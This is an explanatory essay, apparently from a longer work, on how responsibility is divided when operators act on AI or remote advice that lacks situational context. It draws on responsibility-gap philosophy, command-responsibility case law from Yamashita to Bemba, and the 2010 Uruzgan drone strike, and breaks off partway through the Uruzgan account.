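# Who is responsible when a person acts on AI advice that lacks the full context

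## The operator, the adviser and what each can see

People have long acted on advice from others who knew only part of the situation. For example, a doctor may give advice by telephone without examining the patient, and an officer may give it from headquarters without seeing the terrain. When the advice leads to harm, courts and investigators have to work out how to divide responsibility among the person who acted, the adviser, and the organisations behind them.

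Software has made the question more common. A decision-support system sorts information and recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. The organisation that develops and supplies the system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, army or utility, is its *deployer*. The *operator* is the person who takes or approves the action. The *adviser*, human or machine, recommends the action but does not take it. A *remote adviser* is not on the scene and has only the information that sensors, records or the operator provide.

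Suppose a water company uses such a system to advise on releases from a reservoir. After two days of rain, the software recommends opening the spillway gate. The duty engineer checks the water level and the forecast, finds that both support the recommendation, and approves it. Four kilometres downstream, two contractors are repairing a culvert in the riverbed, and the surge badly injures one of them. Their work permit was in a paper file at the company's district office. Nobody had entered it in the software's data, and the engineer's screen did not list works on the river. Opening the gate was right on the facts that she and the software had, but wrong on the actual facts. The permit is a piece of *situational context*, meaning the facts about a particular case that bear on whether an action is right.

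### Four senses of "responsible"

Who is responsible for the injury depends partly on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. It covers anyone or anything that was a cause of the outcome, even if not the main one, and does not imply fault. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether a possible cause was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The engineer's approval, the software's recommendation, the failure to enter the permit in the software's data, and the rain all meet this test.

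Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The engineer's job is to approve or refuse releases, the district office keeps the permits, and the company owes a duty of care to people downstream. Software can have tasks but no duties, because on this account it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Porter and colleagues also ask whether a role is reasonable to assign. It should be clear, suited to its context, possible to perform with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. The company's rules are at fault if they require the engineer to confirm that the river is empty when she cannot see it.

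Legal responsibility means liability to be punished or to pay compensation. In common-law countries a crime generally requires both the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence, the usual ground for a civil claim, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. The engineer has probably committed no crime, but the injured man may have a good claim against the company. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) notes that under vicarious responsibility an employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong even without having helped to cause it.

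Moral responsibility has two levels in this scheme. At the first, an outcome is attributable to a person, so others can reasonably ask for her reasons. At the second, she also deserves resentment or blame for it, which requires that she fell short of a moral duty or of the care others could expect.

Both levels require two conditions to be met. The *control condition* requires that the person could have changed the outcome by acting differently. The *knowledge condition* requires that she knew the relevant facts or should have known them. The engineer had control, since she could have refused the release and nobody was forcing her. Not knowing about the contractors is a good excuse unless she should have known about them. If she was supposed to call the district office before every release and didn't, she no longer has that excuse. Responsibility therefore depends heavily on what a person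 should have known, and the standard for that varies with the setting. International criminal law, for example, has its own standard for military commanders.

Distance can reduce both an operator's knowledge and their control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm obscures the picture, radio signals take 20 minutes to travel, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician could hardly have seen the hole or stopped in time. Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible, and that society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

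### How a fact goes missing

In the reservoir case, the advisory software had no data about people in the water. Responsibility for that kind of omission tends to fall on whoever decided which records the software would use. That could be the company, if it declined to pay for a link to the permit register, or the provider, if it never asked what else happens on the river. The engineer bears some responsibility only if she had reason to know the data was missing.

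The engineer would be much more responsible if she had driven past the culvert on her way to work, seen the contractors' van and not passed this on. The recommendation would be just as sound given the data behind it, but she alone could have connected the van to the recommendation. A poor interface would reduce her responsibility a little. If the system gave her no way to report people in the river, it could not have revised its advice, though she could still have refused to follow it.

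The operator might not have mentioned the permit because she thought the software already had it. She would then not know what the adviser had left out. Suppose her screen reads "downstream check: clear", but the check covers only the river gauges. Most people would take those words to mean that somebody had looked for anyone in danger. She has no reason to look for a fact she thinks the check already covered, which suggests that the people who designed the display and those who trained her to use it are responsible.

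In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators lacked information that the machinery had, although the machinery was controlling the plant rather than advising anyone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the automatic system received the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Thinking that too much water was flowing, they shut off auxiliary pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

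Even an operator who has the missing fact may fail to use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An engineer with this bias might read the permit on her desk and still open the gate because the software is usually right. The habit is hard to break partly because following a reliable adviser is usually sensible. Elish reviews research on related problems that gives some reason to expect this kind of failure: pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, skills fade when a machine takes over a task, and people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute. These findings don't settle who is responsible in a particular case. An engineer who had the permit in front of her meets the knowledge condition, even if automation bias led her to disregard it. But a company that relies on her as its safeguard also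 bears some responsibility if it could have predicted that she would defer to the software.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

So far, somebody has always been at least partly responsible. Some philosophers think that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody is responsible. A *responsibility gap* is a harm that seems to call for blame, although nobody meets the conditions for it.

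Matthias argues that the manufacturer transfers control of a machine to the operator through the operating manual, from which she learns what the machine will do. She is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after delivery. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would do, and nobody in the building was controlling it.

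Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, because if an expert were there to check, nobody would need the program. More generally, he holds that a person cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over her. If he is right, an operator's approval provides the least assurance when that advantage is greatest. Matthias does concede, in a footnote, that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning about their dangers, and this concession restores a good deal of ordinary responsibility.

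Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that no one can properly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the less they determine its choices. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

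Sparrow grants that requiring human approval of every attack would avoid this difficulty for a while. But a version of it returns when the human depends on a machine for the facts. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to interpret radar data and mark objects as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision on whether to fire but relies on the software to identify the target.

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the use of AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean *answerability*, which a person has when others can ask her to explain and justify her conduct. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did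 nothing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but he would wrong the child's family if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him.

Kiener extends this to a self-driving car. Carol designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that grip less well in the wet. Together, these choices lead to a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, although one may have a stronger obligation to do so than the other, and that the same goes for any testers, regulators and designers who contributed to it.

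Kiener's argument seems right about explanations. It does less to answer Matthias and Sparrow, who ask whom it would be fair to blame or punish, because Kiener expressly sets blameworthiness aside. One could accept his whole argument and still find nobody to blame for the crash. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that responsibility gaps exist and that some of them are welcome.

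The gap is probably narrower for advice that lacks context than the learning lifts suggest. The reservoir software behaved normally but hadn't been given a permit that was in the company's own files, because somebody either decided not to provide it or never thought about it. A real gap would require a fact that nobody in the chain could reasonably have obtained, or an error in the advice that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

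### When the wrong person takes the blame

Elish has the opposite worry, that an operator can take the blame for a system he or she barely controlled. She calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the operators at Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it primarily to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators had shut off the pumps, but they did so on misleading information. The clogged pipe that began the trouble had been causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the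 reactor running.

Certification rules can also shift blame onto the operator. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under American standards as long as the pilot gets the specified time to take control. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew stalled the aircraft into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Because the autopilot had done what its certification required, the crew was the only part of the system left to blame. Elish writes that the pilots had enough information to recover, but that long reliance on automation had left them badly placed to use it.

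Her evidence is a small number of famous accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, so it cannot show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The machine gave the technicians no way of knowing about the error. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer.

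Elish writes about public blame. The corresponding legal problem is the *liability sink*, an operator who absorbs liability for outputs that he or she did not create and may not understand. Ryan and colleagues take the term from Lawton and colleagues. One cause, according to Porter and colleagues, is that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, whereas a crumple zone or a liability sink puts the blame on the wrong person. Fixing one can easily produce the other. Someone who fears gaps will want a named human to approve each decision, but if that human lacks the facts or the time to judge, he or she becomes a scapegoat. Sparrow saw this problem in the military case. Making the commanding officer answer for the weapon ensures that somebody is responsible, but risks punishing the officer for something he or she could not control.

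Four questions help to tell these situations apart in an actual case:

- Who lacked the fact?
- Who could have obtained it?
- Who could have stopped the action?
- Whom did the courts, the employer or the public hold responsible?

Whether someone had a fact or could have obtained it bears on the knowledge condition, and whether they could have stopped the action bears on control. At the reservoir, neither the engineer nor the software had the permit, but the company could have obtained it from its own district office. The engineer could have stopped the release, but she had no reason to. If the company dismisses her and still keeps its permits on paper, she is its crumple zone, because she takes the blame while the company leaves the problem unfixed.

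## Command responsibility: judging a commander who had partial information

A military commander is often in the reservoir engineer's position. He answers for events he did not see, and he learns most of what he knows about them from other people's reports. *Command responsibility* is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Since 1945, courts have applied it to commanders who were far from the crimes, and have therefore had to decide when a commander's ignorance is a defense.

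### Yamashita: a general cut off from his troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed on Leyte. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered, raped and tortured civilians and prisoners across the country. The worst massacres took place in February 1945 in Manila, where a naval force stayed to fight although Yamashita had ordered a withdrawal.

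After Japan's surrender, a military commission of five American generals tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita in Manila. The charge alleged that he had failed in his duty to control his troops and had thereby permitted their atrocities, but not that he had ordered them. His lawyers replied that he had not known of the crimes and could not have known. He was in the mountains of northern Luzon, the American advance had broken his communications, and he had only recently taken over many of the units. The prosecutors argued that crimes on this scale could only have happened with his permission or on his secret orders.

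The commission convicted Yamashita in December 1945 and sentenced him to hang. It found that the crimes were widespread, that Japanese officers had often supervised them, and that he had not controlled his troops as the circumstances required, but it did not expressly find that he knew about the crimes.

The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand in February 1946, with two justices dissenting, and the army hanged Yamashita less than three weeks later. The majority held that a commander must take the measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. But it left the evidence to the commission and did not examine whether Yamashita could have taken any such measures. Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and had then condemned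 him for the disorder that followed.

If the defence was right about the communications, Yamashita lacked the facts, could not have obtained them and could not have stopped the killing. The verdict is troubling because nobody established whether the defence was right. The commission wrote that a commander may be criminally liable where atrocities are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. That suggests it blamed him for not trying to find out, which is at least a fault of his own. On a harsher reading of the verdict, he was executed only because he was in command.

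### The Hostages Trial: List's reports and Rendulic's retreat

In 1947 and 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals for crimes in occupied south-eastern Europe and Norway. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces long passages of the judgment, in which the judges treated two generals' ignorance in opposite ways.

Wilhelm List commanded the German forces in the Balkans, where units shot thousands of people in reprisal for attacks by unknown resistance fighters. Reports of the killings went to his headquarters. List never condemned the killings or called anyone to account for them. The judges held that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports sent to his headquarters, since his staff receive them for his benefit, and that being away does not excuse acts that follow from his own policy. They also held that a general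 in charge of occupied territory must demand a fuller report when the one he has is inadequate, and cannot use his failure to do so as a defence.

Lothar Rendulic, who commanded the German army in Lapland, did not know whether Soviet forces meant to advance into Norway by land or land troops behind him by sea, and no report could have told him. In September 1944 Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the German troops there two weeks to leave. Two of his corps had to cover about 1,000 kilometres of bad road to reach Norway while Soviet troops attacked them. In October Germany recalled his four best divisions, which cut his strength by about half. He knew that the Soviet forces had the land routes and ships they needed, but extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

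His troops removed the population of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports so that a pursuing army would find nothing to use. The Soviet army did not follow as far as he had expected.

The prosecutors charged Rendulic with wanton destruction. The Hague Regulations of 1907, a set of treaty rules on land warfare, forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show there had been no such necessity. They still acquitted him on this charge because they had to judge the situation as it appeared to him at the time. The test was whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" based on the conditions then prevailing. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule.

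The rule requires more than honesty. The judges had in mind a commander who weighs all the factors and possibilities before him, so it would hardly cover one who leaves a reconnaissance photograph unopened. Nor did it clear Rendulic of every charge. The judges held that the execution of Italian officers who had resisted German troops at Split was unlawful, and rejected his argument that the officers were irregular fighters. List received a life sentence and Rendulic 20 years, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

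List resembles an engineer who has the permit lying on her desk, because the information he needed was within his reach. Rendulic had no equivalent document to consult, since only the Soviet commanders knew their plans.

### What a prosecutor must prove

The post-war cases fed into written rules. The blog post Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) follows the doctrine into Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and then into Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). It lists three elements:

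1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crimes. He must have had *effective control*, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish what they did. A title is not enough.
2. He knew of the crimes, or the law treats him as having known.
3. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

All of this applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Article 28 also requires that the crime resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

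The treaties differ most on knowledge.

| Provision | Who it covers | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Any superior | He knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders, and people who act as such | He knew or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known |
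| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as a minister or a company director | He knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

Suppose a colonel's soldiers are beating prisoners at a detention post, and two written complaints about the beatings are unread in his inbox. He probably fails the test in Article 86. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held in the Čelebići case (2001) that the information need only have been available to the superior, even if he hadn't read it. But they also held that a superior is not liable merely for failing to look for information if nothing had put him on notice.

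Suppose instead that no complaint arrived because the colonel had never set up a way to make one. Article 86 probably does not make him liable, but Article 28(a) may. In 2009, pre-trial judges at the ICC read "should have known" as requiring commanders to actively find out what their troops are doing, whatever information they already have. A civilian head of the prison service would be harder to convict than the colonel in both situations, because prosecutors would have to show that she had clear information and chose to ignore it.

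### Bemba: the limits on a remote commander

The 2009 decision came in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. The troops murdered, raped and pillaged until they withdrew the following March, while Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. The ICC's trial judges convicted him in 2016 under Article 28(a) and sentenced him to 18 years. They found that he had actually known of the crimes. He was in contact with his field commander by radio and satellite phone, and he had followed the press reports.

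In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. One reason was that the conviction covered acts outside the charges. The other was that the trial judges had wrongly assessed the measures he took, which included setting up inquiries and putting a few soldiers on trial. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where he had limited power to investigate, and had not dealt properly with his claim that he had written to the Central African authorities about the allegations. The majority also said that a court must show what the commander ought to have done at the time, with the means he had, and that comparing the crimes with a list of things he might in theory have done is not enough.

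The majority did not rule on whether Bemba knew about the crimes, so his case is weak support for the idea that distance excuses ignorance. Yamashita's lawyers argued that distance deprived him of both knowledge and control, whereas Bemba had a telephone, and distance limited only what he could do with what he learned. The two dissenting judges would have upheld Bemba's conviction.

The judgment gives a remote superior some protection against hindsight. After a disaster, it is easy to think of another order someone could have sent. Under the majority's approach, prosecutors must explain why that order was reasonable to expect.

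### Strikes that the commander orders himself

Yamashita, List and Bemba faced charges over crimes that other people had committed, but Rendulic was charged over the destruction in Finnmark, which he had ordered himself. A commander who approves an air strike on a machine's recommendation is also acting directly. He is the operator, so the rules that apply to him differ from those for a commander charged over other people's crimes.

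Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. *Feasible* means practicable in the circumstances. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. This is close to the Rendulic rule, but adds that the commander has to use the information he could reasonably get.

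Commanders must also observe *proportionality*, which forbids an attack expected to cause excessive harm to civilians in relation to the military advantage. Dorsey (2025) argues that commanders must do everything the duties of constant care and precaution require before and during that assessment. A commander must therefore check what a building is even when the estimate of civilian deaths is low.

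A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime for which the ICC could convict the commander. The relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) begins with an imaginary case of this kind. An AI system that analyses satellite images marks a building as a weapons store because of its size, heat signatures and pattern of activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes, and it turns out to have been a shelter for displaced families. Scharf and Bazzy think the issue is whether the operator's reliance on the system was a *reasonable* mistake of fact. The wording of Article 32 is more generous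 to the operator. Even an unreasonable mistake can lead to acquittal if the operator truly made it, though judges will find a very unreasonable one hard to believe.

A commander who escapes conviction may still face consequences. National law may punish negligence, and an army can discipline its officers without a criminal trial, as the American military did when it reprimanded officers after the 2010 Uruzgan air strike.

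This makes the law oddly unbalanced. A general can be guilty because he should have known that his soldiers were shooting prisoners, but he is probably not guilty before the ICC if he orders his pilots to bomb a shelter without knowing what it is, even if he should have known.

### Treating software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want to apply the stricter rule to both. They propose that courts treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate", so that a commander answers for its errors under the "should have known" standard. They have in mind systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to select targets in Gaza. Buchan and Tsagourias's 2020 paper, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, had already compared autonomous cyber weapons to soldiers under command.

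The proposal works by translating a commander's three traditional duties:

- Training subordinates becomes designing and testing the software so that it respects the laws of war, and correcting its errors and biases.
- Intervening to prevent violations becomes monitoring the system in real time and being able to override or halt it.
- Disciplining offenders has no equivalent for a machine, so investigators would use the system's records to find the humans at fault.

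Scharf and Bazzy add the duty, from List's case, to seek out reasonably available information. Under this duty, a commander could not simply accept the software's recommendations, just as he may not rely blindly on his officers' assurances. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each has authority over some part of the system.

This is sensible advice on how to supervise a targeting system, but it runs into several difficulties as criminal law. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), objects that the doctrine requires a relationship between individuals, and that control over a weapon differs from control over a person. A soldier can understand an order, refuse it and go to prison for disobeying it. She writes about autonomous weapons, but a program that only recommends targets is not an individual either. Spadaro does accept that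 the doctrine remains useful for defining what a superior must do to prevent war crimes.

A more serious problem is that there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy write that AI has no agency or intent, so a program that mislabels a shelter has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. An analyst who passed on the recommendation and honestly believed it has not committed that crime either. If the analyst knew the building was a shelter, he is a criminal, but he is also a human subordinate, so the ordinary doctrine applies without the need for a digital subordinate.

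The idea that programmers are commanders is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of effective control. A programmer at a supplier may have influenced many strikes without having the power to stop any of them.

Scharf and Bazzy offer a second route, in which the software is a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans who knowingly contribute to its errors are accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and support without committing the crimes himself. But the judges convicted him under Article 25(3)(d), which covers helping a group of people with a common criminal purpose. The helper must aim to further that purpose or know that the group intends the crime. Unlike Katanga's fighters, software has no such intention. The accessory route could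 work against officials who knew that their colleagues intended to bomb civilians and helped them anyway, but that has little to do with honest reliance on bad advice.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapon systems (AWS) on the ground that honest mistakes are a fact of war. Heller points out that a soldier who fires at a vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no crime even if it was full of civilians. He concludes that a responsibility gap for machines matters only if it is larger than the gap that already exists for soldiers.

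Bo accepts that a responsibility gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The analyst thinks the commander pressed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander thinks he acted on good information. Each can point to a flaw in somebody else's work, and people call a failure of the whole process a "mistake". Software adds more people to blame. Bo expects prosecutors to turn to omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and to risks that a user could have foreseen.

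She is right that a series of honest mistakes can conceal a negligent organisation, but that is an argument for changing the law. In 2025 she noted that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. Under current law, Heller has the stronger argument on the narrower point. *War Torts* says that nobody is directly liable for a violation that no one intended or recklessly caused.

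### Strict liability and a presumption of recklessness

*Strict liability* would avoid the problem by allowing conviction without proof of intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a version by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, who would convict people for taking part in a collective system such as an AI-assisted military operation, whatever their individual intent. Williams and Westlake build on *joint criminal enterprise*, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal set out in its 1999 Tadić judgment. The widest form of the doctrine makes a member of a criminal plan guilty of other members' further crimes if those crimes were a foreseeable consequence of the plan.

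Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this widest form requires foreseeability, so it is not strict liability. The Cambodian war crimes court refused to apply this form, and the ICC has never used it. A true strict-liability rule would require amending the Rome Statute, and Scharf and Bazzy doubt that states would agree to a new treaty that restricts their armed forces.

Murphy's objection in the Yamashita case is a better reason for caution. Suppose a supplier updates a targeting program overnight without telling the army that the new version confuses water tanks with missile launchers. A strict rule would convict the commander who used it the next morning, even though he did not know about the fault and could not have found out. Strict liability makes more sense for compensation, where the state would pay the victims and nobody would go to prison.

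*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) makes a milder proposal. Courts would presume that a commander was reckless if he authorised a high-risk decision-support system or failed to prevent its use. He could rebut the presumption by proving that he had exercised due diligence in deploying it. Fault would still matter, but the commander would have to supply the evidence. This makes practical sense because the army normally holds the test results, warnings and error logs, and prosecutors may be unable to reconstruct why an opaque system produced a given recommendation.

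Under Cho's rule, a commander would not be convicted over the supplier's overnight update if he could show that he had asked for notice of changes and tested the versions he knew about. A commander who had never asked for an error rate would risk conviction.

Any such rule would have to overcome Article 67 of the Rome Statute, which gives an accused person the right not to bear "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". Recklessness would also be a problem, because ICC judges have read the general requirement of intent and knowledge in Article 30 to exclude it. The proposal would therefore probably need an amendment to the Statute or a national legislature willing to adopt it. An army could adopt something similar for itself much sooner, by requiring officers to record the checks they made before using a system and disciplining those who made none.

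### What a commander with better tools should have known

Modern armies have far more data about their own troops than List or Yamashita had. Logs record each strike, drones film patrols, and software can sort complaints by unit and date. This suggests that a commander today should have known more. If unread paper reports at headquarters counted as notice to List, a warning in a commander's electronic queue should count as well. A general who could use such a system would struggle to argue that he had lost contact with his troops.

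There has to be a limit to what a commander is expected to know. If the system issues 4,000 alerts a day, a prosecutor who knows the outcome can always find the one that mattered. The Bemba majority warned against this kind of hindsight. A commander should be judged on whether a competent commander with the same staff would have arranged for that alert to reach him. Much then depends on how the alerts were filtered. A supplier or staff officer who ranks reports of civilian deaths below reports of broken vehicles keeps the commander from seeing them, and shares responsibility for his ignorance.

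Roff (2022) argues that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI-enabled autonomous systems carry out tasks across a mission. She proposes replacing it with a standard of "reasonability", which militaries would have to support by educating and training their commanders and operators. She would also hold the people who review new weapons and confirm their compliance accountable for their diligence at the time of purchase.

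The second part of her proposal is persuasive, because a reviewer with months and a test range can find faults that a colonel in a command post cannot. But "impossible" seems too strong. A commander cannot audit a model's internal workings, but he can ask how often it has been wrong, how old its data are and what kinds of building it was never tested on. If nobody can tell him, he has reason to doubt the tool.

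A commander often lacks time even more than information. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines an officer who receives a recommended target, with a confidence score of 0.94, at 2.47 in the morning. An ally supplied the model, and an intelligence cell whose members the officer has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. He has 90 seconds to decide, and his legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise him. According to the article, the reasonable-commander test still applies, but Australia's published doctrine does not explain what the test requires of him in those 90 seconds.

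The article proposes several procedures to fill the gap. The operator would read out the confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Riskier strikes would need a second officer's approval. The legal adviser would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and what the commander would ask if he had ten more seconds.

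These procedures would make it easier to show later what the commander knew. They could also become a formality, since an officer can acknowledge a score of 0.94 without knowing what it measures. The 90-second limit may also be somebody's choice. If a missile launcher is about to fire, the enemy has set the deadline, and only a quick check is feasible. If headquarters imposed the deadline to get through more targets in a night, those who set it are responsible for the checks the commander had no time to make.

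Holding commanders with better tools to a higher standard gives them a reason to avoid the tools. An officer who never installs the complaints software receives no alerts, and may be safer from liability under Article 86 as a result. Article 28(a) gives him less protection because it includes a duty to find out.

### When refusing the tool is the fault

If a tool would prevent wrongful deaths, a commander who refuses it may be to blame for the deaths that follow. Heller argues that human soldiers misjudge targets because of bias, fear and anger, which machines do not have. Herwin Meerveld and colleagues state this conclusion in the title of their 2023 article, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. Article 57 gives the argument some legal support. If a program can check a proposed target against a current list of schools and hospitals in five seconds, the check is feasible,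 and a commander who skips it because they dislike computers has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

Lawyers have had a similar debate about precision-guided bombs. The usual view is that there is no general duty to buy or use them, but a commander who has them available may have to use them when they would spare civilians and the military situation allows it.

It is hard to show that the tool is more accurate. Bo points out that armies publish few statistics on human targeting errors, so there is often nothing to compare the machine with. An accuracy rate is also based on a sample of past data and may not hold in a new town or a new phase of the war. Many states acknowledge that it is hard to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting.

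A tool that improves accuracy can still lead to more deaths if it also makes it easier to attack. Suppose a staff without software approves 100 strikes a month and misidentifies the target in 8 of them. With the software, the error rate halves to 4 per cent, but the staff approves 500 strikes a month and hits the wrong target in 20. A commander who refused the software for that reason would have a good case, although he could do better by using it to check the original 100 strikes.

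A commander's refusal to use an AI tool is hardest to excuse when the tool only checks targets that the staff have already chosen, takes little time, and has performed well in tests under similar conditions. A commander who turns down a system because the supplier will not disclose its error rate is much easier to excuse, since he has asked for the missing fact.

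## The Uruzgan air strike of 2010: a ground commander and a distant drone crew

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing at least 15 civilians and perhaps as many as 23. The Army captain who ordered the attack was miles away and could not see the vehicles. As the operator, he relied on advice from a crew in Nevada flying a Predator drone and analysts in Florida watching its video. No AI recommended the strike, so the case shows what can go wrong with human advisers alone, before armies adopted AI-assisted target lists.

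Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the American command in Afghanistan. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of the radio traffic and cockpit conversations, published after a freedom-of-information request. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, combines that record with the testimony McHale collected.

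### The people watching the convoy

During the night, helicopters had landed a 12-man Special Forces team and Afghan troops at the village of Khod. Intercepted radio talk suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship had been watching vehicles about 5.5 km to the north but left at 5.34 a.m. because they were low on fuel. After that, the captain depended on the Predator.

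In Florida, *screeners* studied the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew in Nevada read these messages while watching the same video. The drone's pilot spoke by radio to the *joint terminal attack controller*, the specialist on the ground team who directs aircraft. The controller informed the captain. The screeners could not speak to either man on the ground. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), the lead screener was a civilian who worked for the contractor SAIC and oversaw six enlisted analysts.

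### How two children became one adolescent

At 5.36 the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and at 5.38 they reported two. The drone crew did not believe them. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report rifles. He told the controller that the screeners were reporting a "possible rifle" and "two possible children". They had actually reported a possible weapon and two children, so he had made the report of a weapon more specific and the report of children less certain.

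He later told McHale that the crew added "possible" when they were unsure of a screener's report. The original wording is in some doubt. A sergeant read the chat messages into McHale's record without the word "possible", but he later maintained that all such reports were "possible" before the attack.

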